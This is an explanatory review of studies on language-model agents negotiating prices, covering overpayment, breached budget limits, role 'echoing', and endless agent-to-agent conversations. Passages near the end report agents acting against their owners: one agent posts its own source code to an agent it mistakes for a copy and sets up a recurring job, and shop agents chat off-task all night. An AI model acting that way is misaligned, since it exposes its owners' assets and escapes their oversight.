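Liu and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 different personalities. A buyer's agent playing a busy professional scored between 44 and 66 out of 100 overall, depending on the seller's personality, while a budget-conscious buyer scored between 88 and 93. They think the busy buyer conceded too early, which pulled the price away from the midpoint. If so, a hint that the owner is short of time can be enough to make an agent settle sooner and on worse terms.

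### Paying more than the list price

Some buyer agents paid more than the retail price, even though their prompts included that price. This happened mostly at the highest budget. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen2.5 models overpaid to some degree, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not.

Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these haggles and found that the trouble often began when the seller's agent asked about the buyer's budget. In an invented example, the seller's agent asks, "What's your budget for the Camry?" The buyer's agent answers that it can spend up to $32,000. The seller's agent then offers the car for $30,000, and the buyer's agent accepts without objecting that this is $3,005 above the list price of $26,995.

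Zhu and colleagues write that they told buyers not to disclose their budget unless strictly necessary, but the buyer's prompt they print forbids revealing "internal thoughts or strategy" and doesn't mention keeping the budget secret. A more explicit instruction might have prevented some of the overpayment, though a competent buyer would refuse to pay above list price even after revealing its budget.

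Sellers can also raise the price without learning the buyer's budget. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had three Gemini models buy a camera from a seller who opened at either $520 or $550. The higher opening price raised the average final price by $5 to $15. The buyers resisted at least half of the $30 increase, so they did more than mechanically split the difference, but they still paid more because of an opening price the seller could choose freely.

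### Breaking their own limits

Zhu and colleagues counted how often each model accepted a price over its budget as a buyer, or below its cost as a seller. The rates are shares of all haggles, including those that ended without a deal.

| Model | Over budget (buyer) | Below cost (seller) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
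| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate how often agents broke their limits in the difficult cases. Buyers overspent only at the three lowest of the five budgets. If Zhu and colleagues ran the same number of haggles at each budget, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in about 20% of the haggles at those three, and o3 in about 4.5%. Most sellers accepted a loss more often when the buyer's budget was below cost. Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those haggles, and o4-mini did so occasionally, though it never sold at a loss otherwise.

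The weakest models did worst as both buyers and sellers, but among the stronger models, failure rates don't fall steadily as ability rises. GPT-4o-mini overspent least often. o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, overspent about eight times as often, but they were the most reliable sellers. Some of the smaller differences may come from misread prices and acceptances.

Zhu and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5's overspending is above 10%, but their table lists 6.25%. The main tables cover nine models but part of the appendix covers only six, so the higher figure may be left over from an earlier version of the study.

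Weak seller agents also gave away a lot of money without breaking their limits. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.11%. It got 17.35% when the seller was GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues put the seller's loss at 14% of revenue, but the percentage loss in profit can be much larger. The Camry seller's profit, for example, would drop from about $3,750 at the smaller discount to about $715 at the larger one.

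### Buyers that take back their offers

When people haggle, their offers usually move towards each other, but Oh and colleagues found that some agents, especially smaller ones, withdrew concessions. In their example, a GPT-4o-mini buyer with a $500 budget haggles over a camera with a Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. The seller asks $550, then $515, then $500. The buyer offers $480, then $475, then $450, and then $480 again, which the seller accepts.

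Oh and colleagues call this irrational, because the shifting offers make it unclear what the buyer is willing to pay. But the buyer got the camera at its own opening price, and the lower offers may have worked as a threat. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that odd tactics can get agents a low price, but expect many to stall against a human. They give one transcript and no count of how often reversals happen, so we can't tell whether reversals help or hurt buyers on average.

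The seller's agent made a clearer mistake. In its private notes, it first planned to sell for more than $400 but later rejected $450 as "below my cost". Nothing about the camera had changed, so the agent seems to have lost track of its own price limit. A seller that did this at the turn limit would lose a profitable deal.

*TERMS-Bench* bans reversals by requiring each of the buyer's offers to be at least as high as the last. The rule would have blocked the $475 and $450 offers, but it wouldn't have helped the seller's agent remember its cost.

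### What changes with stronger models

Zhu and colleagues combined the failures they measured into one risk score and compared it with bargaining skill. Models that bargained better had lower risk scores, with a correlation of −0.67. But with only six models, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about one time in seven.

The newer results separate deal rate from price, which this score combines. Strong models nearly always reach a deal, but they don't always get a good price. Oh and colleagues tested six newer models as buyers against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller whose opening price was always above the buyer's budget. They tried an ordinary prompt, a fixed schedule that raised the buyer's offer steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget, and a prompt that had the buyer estimate the seller's cost and work out how good each possible deal would be. For three of the six buyers, they report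 the average gain per haggle, counting failed haggles as zero, which the table shows next to the deal rate.

| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | Fixed schedule | Prompt with cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6%, $22.50 | 50.4%, $25.10 | 99.1%, $30.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100%, $14.40 | 12.2%, $6.30 | 99.8%, $24.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8%, $6.10 | 67.1%, $40.60 | 99.8%, $19.60 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost every deal but paid $295 on average, out of an average budget of about $301. This looks like the early settlement that Zhu and colleagues saw, where the buyer accepts the first price it can afford. With the fixed schedule, Sonnet lost a third of the deals but still gained more than six times as much per haggle as it did with the ordinary prompt. A buyer can therefore close almost every deal and still bargain very badly. The cost-estimating prompt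 roughly tripled Sonnet's gain without reducing the number of deals, so at least part of the weakness comes from the instructions.

The same fixed schedule failed in different ways with different sellers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, kept bargaining until it reached an impasse, while DeepSeek-V3.2 tended to quit early. Oh and colleagues gave their agents an action for quitting, so a stubborn buyer could lose a deal quickly instead of deadlocking. Quitting early reduces the number of messages, but a seller that quits too soon loses deals that a few more rounds might have closed.

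Stronger models also miss gains when they negotiate over more than price. In the later version of AgenticPay, agents also negotiate terms such as delivery speed and lease length. Raising the price only moves money from one side to the other, but faster delivery increases the total surplus if it matters a lot to the buyer and costs the seller little. Liu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents usually reached an agreement, but their contracts often missed these gains, and the best model scored only 42.3 out of 100.

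## Haggles with binding offers and hidden limits

Some experimenters have the agents submit each offer as a separate software command, so that no one has to extract prices from the text. They also set both sides' reservation prices. They can then measure exactly where a price falls in the bargaining range, how fast each side conceded and whether either went past its limit.

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of such haggles between five models from 2025, all of which now have successors. Every model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 haggles. In a third of the listings, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. The seller posted the first price. The agents could then make or answer offers, send messages, look up past prices for the item, pass the turn or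 quit. Their prompts advised ambitious opening offers and smaller and smaller concessions, and instructed them to calculate their own gain before each offer. Models might bargain worse without this advice.

### Deals and shares of the surplus

The table covers the 400 listings where a deal was possible. The surplus figures are average shares across the haggles that ended in a deal. DeepSeek-V3's deal rates are approximate because they come from dividing its overall score by its share of the surplus.

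| Model | Deals as buyer | Surplus as buyer | Deals as seller | Surplus as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35.1% | 92% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

Deal rates were high throughout, and the models differed far more in their share of the surplus than in how often they reached a deal. Sellers took the larger share in nearly every pairing, probably helped by posting the first price.

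Models bargaining with copies of themselves didn't reliably reach an even split. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 came close, with 48.5% for the buyer and 51.5% for the seller, but between two copies of o3 the seller took 67.7%. Liang and Xu found an even wider spread in their supply-contract negotiations, where the buyer's share was 38% between copies of GPT-5.2, 54% between copies of Gemini 3 Pro and 91% between copies of Qwen3-Max. Evidently, two agents with identical training can bargain quite differently when one is the buyer and the other is the seller.

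### Why high openings and measured concessions paid

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit on average, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of the remaining distance to its limit per round. With the chair's $60 limit, it would ask about $182, then $115, then $85, the first of these prices the buyer can afford. A seller that opened as high but gave up only a tenth of the distance per round would still be asking $132 after five concessions, and would probably lose the sale.

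A little arithmetic shows why the high opening pays. Suppose both sides give up the same fraction of the remaining distance to their own limits in each round. Let *A* be how far the seller opens above its limit, and *D* how far the buyer opens below its own. When the two offers meet, each side still has the same fraction *r* of its opening distance left, so *rA* + *rD* equals the surplus. The seller keeps *rA* of it:

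seller's share = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

If the chair's seller opens at $100 and the buyer at $50, both are $40 from their limits and they meet at $75. If the seller opens at $180 instead, its share of the surplus is 120/160, or 75%, and they meet at $82.50. The seller gets more by opening higher and still makes the sale, provided the concessions are large enough for the offers to meet in time. Real agents don't follow a rule this simple, but it gives a rough idea of how o3 could take 77% of the surplus and still close nearly every sale.

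The opposite approach worked badly for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer. In each round, it gave up 67% of the remaining distance to its limit, compared with 47% for o3. If both started at $50 with a $90 limit, two concessions at those rates would take Flash to about $86 and o3 to about $79. The seller would then know that Flash's owner can pay $86, and would have little reason to go lower. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, in which a seller lowers its price in steps to find out what each buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus when it sold to Flash.

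Flash had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, even though it conceded quickly. Bergemann and colleagues associate the low rate with Flash walking away more often. Perhaps a buyer that is close to its limit after two moves has almost nothing left to offer a seller whose price is still above that limit, and so quits. Bergemann and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

The general lesson is based on only five models, which differ in much more than their concession rates. Flash did well as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest seller to concede, showed the expected trade-off, as it got a large share of the surplus but had the lowest deal rate among sellers.

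### Agreeing to a loss

When a deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in fewer than 1% of haggles. When no price could satisfy both limits, buyers almost never overpaid, but some sellers sold at a loss, depending on the buyer. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 23 of 200 such haggles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 19 of 200. The averages Bergemann and colleagues report across all five buyers imply that neither seller did this with any other buyer.

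Self-play would therefore have missed the problem. GPT-4.1 looked safe when it bargained with itself, and o3 never sold at a loss to anyone. The failure appeared only when a seller that would give in under pressure met a buyer that bargained hard. These failures may have been concession spirals, but the violation rates don't show how the sellers came to accept a loss.

The loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's study seem to have a different cause. Their agents agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller could check its profit by multiplying the quantity by its unit cost, but the buyer had to estimate how many units it would sell. Buyers accepted losses in 5.1% of negotiations and sellers in 1.4%, the reverse of the pattern in the tournament. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

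Those mistakes came mostly from two older models that don't reason before answering. Negotiations ended in a loss-making deal 36.2% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B. The three strongest models never made such a deal when negotiating with copies of themselves. Better arithmetic might not have helped GPT-4.1 against o3, since the tournament's prompts already required sellers to calculate their gain.

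Newer models still make such mistakes occasionally. *Who Should Know What?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price worse than no deal in 8.9% of haggles when the prompt gave only its own limit. The rate fell to 5.6% when the prompt also indicated whether a good deal was possible, and to zero when the prompt gave both limits. All three prompts included the model's own limit, which in principle was enough to avoid the mistake.

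### What the extra rounds bought

Liang and Xu's agents had no way to quit, yet only 24 of 2,160 same-model negotiations reached the ten-round limit without a deal. The other 98.9% ended in agreement after an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with the 1.25 that fully rational bargainers would have needed.

That benchmark depends on the one thing the seller doesn't know, whether the buyer expects high or low demand. If the buyer moves first, its offer reveals which it expects, and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, it makes an offer that suits only a buyer who expects high demand. A buyer who expects low demand refuses, and the two agree in the second round. One case in four takes two rounds and the rest take one, so the average is 1.25 rounds.

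The models' sellers opened differently, proposing an average of 60.5 units when expected demand was either 80 or 40, almost exactly halfway between the two. This resembles midpoint settlement, but the sellers split the difference between two possible buyers instead of two prices. An order of 60 is too small for the high-demand buyer and too large for the low-demand one, so the agents needed further rounds to correct it.

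The agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay. When the discounting in their prompts is counted, they captured 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the rational benchmark. The 66.2% figure matters only if delay really reduces a deal's value that much.

The strongest models took more rounds on average than the weakest group (3.25 against 2.75), but they also captured more of the undiscounted surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). Even among the top models, though, some extra rounds gained little. Qwen3-Max needed 3.75 rounds to capture 98.7%, while GPT-5.2 captured 98.2% in 2.68.

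### The midpoint of the limits or of the offers

Two agents divide the surplus evenly only if they settle on a price halfway between their true limits. Settling halfway between their opening offers favors the agent whose offer was more extreme. An experimenter needs to know both the limits and the offers to tell these two outcomes apart.

In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The agents could only make an offer or counteroffer, accept, reject, or end the conversation. Each side had ten possible limits from $1,000 to $1,900, and the agents haggled ten times for every combination. They traded 91.8% of the time when the buyer's limit was higher than the seller's, and about 5% of the time when it was lower. The average price differed from the midpoint of the true limits by about 8.7% of the surplus.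 For the chair, that would be $2.61 above or below $75.

This deal rate is higher than expected from perfectly rational agents. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, even the best rules produce only about 56% of worthwhile deals. The comparison is loose, because the Gemini agents didn't know how the limits were distributed. Still, it suggests they held out less than would have best served their own interests.

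The sample haggles make the average price look less impressive. The seller's limit is $1,000, the buyer's is $1,100, and the seller opens at $2,000. In one haggle the buyer first offers $1,000 and they settle at $1,100, which gives the seller the whole surplus. In another the buyer first offers $700 and they settle at $1,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus. The agents didn't split the difference between their opening offers, since the midpoints, $1,500 and $1,350, were more than the buyer could pay. But neither deal was at the midpoint of their limits, $1,050, even though the two prices average to that.

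In a sample haggle from Bergemann and colleagues, the seller of a used laptop will accept as little as $900 and the buyer will pay up to $1,200. They open at $1,400 and $950, whose midpoint is $1,175, but settle at $1,050, exactly halfway between their limits. The agents could have reached this price without knowing each other's limits. By the formula above, two agents that concede in proportion will settle near the midpoint of their limits whenever they open about equally far from their own limits.

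In the evidence so far, including Oh and colleagues' camera haggles, opening offers influence the price but don't determine it. A convincing test of whether agents settle at the midpoint by reflex would vary the limits and the opening offers separately and examine individual prices instead of averages.

An offer of exactly half seems to have a special appeal when both sides know the sum being divided. For *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) entered a program with fixed rules in a competition against humans, language-model agents and other programs. In one game, the players took turns proposing how to divide a known sum. In comparable games, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61% of offers of 48%.

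The version of the program that always opened with an even split also accepted lower offers early. It finished 66% of its games in the first round, compared with about 50% for the standard version, but scored worse overall. These results don't show what two language models would do with hidden limits, because the sum was public and many of the opponents may not have been language models.

In the same competition's price haggle, Srivastava and Aqlan's program sometimes waited until the second-to-last round and then offered a price at about the other side's limit. Opponents accepted 216 of 246 such offers, and the program typically got 99% of the surplus. This is close to what theory predicts when one side has to accept an offer or get nothing.

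### How the other side's tone changes concessions

When two models haggle, it can be hard to tell which one caused a bad result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, which replaces one of the models with a program. The program has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a temperament, and it uses formulas to set its prices and decide when to accept or leave. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 haggles against the program. In a third of those haggles, no price fell within both sides' limits.

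Twelve of the 13 models closed between 95% and 99.9% of the possible deals. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate but captured only 52% of the available surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. In 7,800 impossible haggles, the models made only one deal. This reassuringly suggests that they keep to their limits, although the program may not press a seller as effectively as o3 did.

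The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which closed 52% of possible deals and captured 19% of the surplus. It did worse than three simple rules that conceded 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit at each offer. The fastest rule did best, capturing 39% of the surplus, while the slowest captured 27%. So conceding slowly isn't always an advantage, at least against a program that decides whether to accept based partly on how the other side has been conceding.

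Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of the program whose messages reflected its temperament with versions whose messages revealed little. All 13 models captured less surplus when the messages were revealing, by 1 to 6 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear for nine of them. The extra information shouldn't have hurt, because an agent can always ignore a message. Zhang and colleagues think warm messages led the agents to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour erratic.

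If they are right, a friendly tone can prompt the kind of concession that contributes to a spiral, even if the other side hasn't changed its price. The effect was smaller in all eleven models that Zhang and colleagues retested with real products from Amazon's catalogue. The agents could see a reference price in the retest, so they probably relied less on tone.

Longer haggles didn't help the models understand the program either. The agents estimated the program's limit, urgency and temperament after each round, and over ten rounds every leading model's estimates stayed about as inaccurate or got worse. An agent still exchanging messages in round eight may therefore have learned little since round two.

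Correct information about the program didn't always help a model bargain better. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini the program's limit, urgency and temperament, it still fell almost as far short of the best possible play as before, because it couldn't act on what it was told. Claude Opus 4.7 made up its whole shortfall when given the same information, so it had mainly lacked the facts.

### Replies the software could not use

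Machine-readable offers remove ambiguity, but agents can fail by producing invalid replies. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine older open-weight models in a simulated freight market where shippers bought transport from carriers. The models bargained with rule-based and optimizing programs. Each side had six turns per haggle and couldn't take back a concession. An agent that failed to produce a valid reply in three attempts forfeited the haggle.

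In one haggle, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was the shipper. It followed every rule and made five offers, rising from $2,800 to $2,975, but the carrier's program refused it on the last turn. Since the logs don't include the carrier's prices, we can't tell whether the carrier also made concessions or whether a deal was close. The failed haggle did limited damage, because a shipper haggled with several carriers at once. The results table shows that this model found a carrier on all 40 of its days as a shipper.

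A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost a haggle because of a formatting error. It tried to accept but included the price, $3,022.19, in a field that had to be empty. The software prompted it again, and the model sent the same reply twice more and forfeited. This repetition loop occurred within a single turn, so the carrier's program would never have received the repeated replies.

Correct formatting might not have saved that deal. Two turns earlier, the model had sent a well-formed acceptance, but the software rejected it because the offered price didn't meet the model's own limit. That strict checking, which later made the model forfeit, protected the model's owner from a loss.

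The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a match on only one day in 40. Its replies took about 92 seconds on average, and the limit was 90 seconds. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute the slow replies to their computer, whose graphics card couldn't hold the whole model, so a faster machine might have prevented most of the failures.

Forfeits can also distort the scores. This model hardly ever managed to reply, but as a carrier it still significantly outscored the simplest rule-based program, because a day without a match counted as zero and that program lost money on average by making bad deals.

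### When both sides know the limits

If hidden limits prevent some good deals, revealing them might help. *Who Should Know What?* reports how ten models bargained with copies of themselves under different levels of disclosure. In the one-to-one haggles, it compares agents that knew only whether a worthwhile deal existed with agents that knew both exact limits.

Exact limits often made deals more likely but less even. With four messages allowed, GPT-5.1's deal rate rose from 70% to 93.3%. Among completed deals, the evenness score, which is four times the product of the two sides' shares, fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (a 94–6 split). With six messages, Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, and its evenness score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

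The side that made the last offer usually won. In two-message haggles, one agent names a price and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they named the price and 0.4% when the buyer did. In six-message haggles with full disclosure, GPT-5.1 used the last possible offer 57% of the time, and in about three quarters of those cases it demanded more than it had before.

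Most models reached more even deals when they had more messages. Claude Opus 5.5's evenness score under full disclosure rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. When failed haggles were counted as zero, seven of the ten models scored higher with exact limits than without them in six-message haggles, so full disclosure didn't generally reduce trade between one buyer and one seller.

Knowing everyone's exact limits reduced trade in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price, and the software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. When the agents knew only how everyone's limits ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 captured 97.4%. When they knew the exact limits, those shares dropped to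 64.1% and 62.1%.

With all ten models, sellers asked for more above their costs, and with nine, buyers offered less relative to what the goods were worth to them. In the chair example, a seller who knows that the buyer can pay $90 might ask $85, while a buyer who knows that the seller would take $60 might bid $65. The chair then goes unsold, although a sale would have produced $30 of surplus. In a haggle, either agent could have changed its price after seeing the other's, but the auction gave them only one try.

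## Long agent-to-agent talk: lost roles, repetition and message volume

Unlike bidders in a one-shot auction, two haggling agents can keep replying to each other for as long as the software allows. In a long conversation, even when the prices look normal, an agent can take on the other side's role, and the two can start repeating themselves or keep talking after they have finished bargaining.

### Buyers that speak for the seller

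In *Echoing*, a study from the software company Salesforce, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of agents. Three of the four settings were sales (hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies), and the fourth was a medical consultation. They paired 22 versions of the customer's agent, built on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with three versions of the seller's agent, for 66 configurations. Each agent had its own instructions, tools and private scoring rule, and saw nothing of the other agent except its messages. A conversation ended when either agent made a tool call to end it, when the task was complete, or when each agent had taken 12 turns.

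An agent is echoing when it drifts out of its assigned role and into its conversation partner's. For example, a buyer's agent is echoing if it tells the hotel "we look forward to welcoming you", but not if it just agrees to a high price. To find such cases, Shekkizhar and colleagues had GPT-4o check each finished conversation for a message whose language, perspective or aims belonged to the other side.

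Echoing rates ran from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Across the sales settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% with industrial supplies to 58% with cars. The average was 32.8% for models that reason before answering and 37.7% without reasoning. Whether models reasoned a little or a lot made almost no difference. Two older Llama models echoed only about 10% of the time, so weak models weren't always the worst. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

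The exact rates of echoing depend on which model judges the conversations. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of 150 conversations. But on another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%.

Customers' agents did most of the echoing in all three sales settings. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that models are trained more to serve customers than to act as them. However, they tested far more models as customers than as sellers, and they chose sellers that seldom echoed, so the comparison is uneven. Echoing was rarer overall in the medical setting, perhaps because the roles of doctor and patient are more distinct. The smaller Llama model was an exception, echoing in 30% of medical conversations compared with 11.5% in sales.

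The agents completed their task in 93.2% of all runs, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those runs. A deal rate would therefore not have revealed the problem. Because they didn't check the incomplete runs, we also can't tell from their figures whether echoing makes some deals fall through.

### How a buyer concedes without being pressed

In one conversation, a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent is booking a hotel room from a GPT-4o agent. The hotel's agent says that late checkout would add $20, bringing the price to $160 a night, and asks whether to go ahead. The buyer's agent replies that it has saved the offer "for you", repeats the details at $160 and asks whether the hotel's agent would like to finalize the booking. The hotel's agent then confirms the room at that price. The buyer's agent could have declined the extra, asked for it free or tried to lower the price.

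The hotel's agent applied no pressure beyond asking one question. Once the buyer's agent was speaking as hotel staff, it treated $160 as a price to announce instead of resisting it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues print a sample set of instructions for the buyer's agent, which give it a budget of $150. The agent gains a point for every dollar below the budget, loses one for every dollar above it, and gets three points for late checkout. If the agent in this conversation had the same instructions, it gave up 20 points to gain three and went $10 over its budget.

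Echoing, however, left one car buyer $1,000 better off. The dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a Toyota RAV4, plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, sounding like a salesperson, offered to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted. In another hotel booking, the buyer's agent secured a rate of $140 before it started welcoming the guest.

Staying in role didn't guarantee a good price either. In the conversation that Shekkizhar and colleagues present as a success, the hotel's agent quotes a Claude Sonnet 4 buyer $170. The buyer says this pushes its budget and asks for a discount or free breakfast. The hotel's agent offers the room with breakfast for $175, and the buyer accepts. Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't measure how echoing changes prices on average, so the $160 booking shows how echoing can cause a bad deal but not how often it does.

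### Why the roles slip

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. One explanation is that the transcript grows while the instructions stay the same length, so the instructions influence each reply less and less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this idea and cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. In a pilot analysis of conversations among several agents, *ATC* (2026) found that agents that left their own role often moved towards another agent's. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76, though this is partly expected because a turn that fits another agent's role usually doesn't fit the speaker's own.

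But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so turn 7.6 was usually close to the end. In the hotel examples, the slip came while the agents were confirming the booking, which is normally the hotel's job. The slip may therefore have been triggered by the closing stage of the sale rather than the length of the conversation. Negotiations that ran for twenty turns without nearing a deal would help separate the two explanations.

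The instructions may also have caused some of the confusion. The sample prompt calls the buyer a "customer agent", promises it a commission and says it has "flexibility in pricing and room assignments". That sounds more like a description of a hotel clerk than of a guest. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried clearer versions, including one that said the agent represented only the customer's interests, but left the line about pricing in place. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least 64% of conversations. Adding a clear sentence therefore wasn't enough, though these tests don't show whether a prompt that was clear throughout would work better.

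Another possible cause is the way the program labels the transcript. In the usual chat format, a model's own messages are labelled "assistant" and the other party's are labelled "user". The hotel's messages therefore reach the buyer's agent under the label normally used for someone it should help. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 Pro buyer's agent referred to "the user" in its private reasoning while planning a polite end to its conversation with the hotel.

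Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, tested the effect of the labels directly. They simulated advice conversations between a client and a responder, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings. In one version, the client's agent received an ordinary transcript with role labels. In the other, the program relabelled the transcript for each agent, marking its own messages "self" and the other agent's "partner" without changing their wording.

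Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with the relabelled one. A model acting as judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, but the reviewers disagreed every time. None of these agents was bargaining over a price. Still, if changing the labels can remove echoing altogether, at least some of it comes from the software around the models. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that making agents state their role in every reply also reduces echoing.

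Message labels can mislead an agent about who is speaking. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), agents talked on a private chat server whose software tagged messages from an agent called Flux with Flux's user ID. Flux took these messages to be from a second copy of itself and began posting its own source code so that the two could compare. It took about six minutes to sort out the mistake and end the conversation.

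### Chatting through the night

The best-known cases of endless talk between agents come from outside price bargaining. Some of these agents were assigned to run a business, some had no task, and some were following instructions to keep replying.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small office shop. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, running on the same underlying model. Seymour Cash was supposed to set targets and curb Claudius's discounts, and the two discussed business in their own chat channel. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had been chatting all night and had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In the published excerpt, Seymour Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius replies with even longer praise.

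The agents claim in the excerpt that their supposed business triumph took 12 hours and 47 minutes, but this isn't a reliable measure of the chat's length. Anthropic gives no message count or cost. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the habit.

Anthropic has studied such conversations more systematically by connecting two copies of a model and giving them no task. It reports the results in its system cards, which describe a model's testing. For the Claude Opus 4 card, published in May 2025, Anthropic analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The copies nearly always began by discussing philosophy and moved on to thanking each other effusively. Most conversations ended in spiritual language, emoji or blank messages, and one contained the same emoji 2,725 times.

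Giving the model a task made this less common but didn't prevent it. In automated tests where Opus 4 had a specific task or role, it drifted into the same kind of talk within 50 turns about 13% of the time. A long negotiation could drift in a similar way, though Anthropic didn't test one.

Conversations between newer models still become repetitive, but their content has changed. Anthropic reports in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the spiritual talk disappeared with the 4.5 generation of models. Instead, 57% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6, and 66% between copies of Sonnet 4.6, shrank to exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't stop.

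Two models can fall into repetition without being instructed to. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) fed each model's output to the other, starting from a single sentence and with no other prompt. Many conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing similar text. The program cut off every output at 50 tokens, often mid-sentence, which may have made repetition more likely.

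### The nine-day exchange

Shapira and colleagues began studying loops after a false alarm. Two of their agents seemed stuck answering each other, and the owner panicked and shut one down. But a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more.

The researchers then tried to create a real loop. They asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. The exchange in which Flux mistook its own messages for those of a copy of itself also ended without help. They finally succeeded by telling Ash and Flux to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During it, the agents designed a coordination protocol, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash.

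This shows that a single careless instruction, even from someone who doesn't own the agents, can start an exchange with no end. It isn't evidence that agents spontaneously talk for days, since these agents were doing what they had been told. A seller could presumably try something similar by asking a buyer's agent to reply to every message with another question.

### Why thanks and goodbyes keep a chat going

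In the basic turn loop, every message triggers another, so a model can't end a conversation by falling silent. In one conversation between copies of Opus 4, the agents wrote "[Silence]" and "[Perfect stillness]", and the program passed these messages on for a reply.

Thanks and goodbyes are a particular problem because politeness calls for a reply to both. *MARG* (2024), which describes a group of agents that review scientific papers, reports loops in which the lead agent thanked the others after the work was done, they replied "you're welcome", and it thanked them for replying. These loops usually decayed into identical messages, so the program now checks for duplicates and instructs the agent not to send them again. That check would miss thanks that were worded differently each time.

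Agents can recognise this problem and still be unable to stop it. In a conversation printed in the Mythos Preview system card, one copy of the model promises not to answer any more symbols. The other thanks it and agrees to let this be the last word. The next message is a turtle emoji, and more goodbyes follow. The first copy couldn't keep its promise because the program kept prompting for replies until the thirtieth turn.

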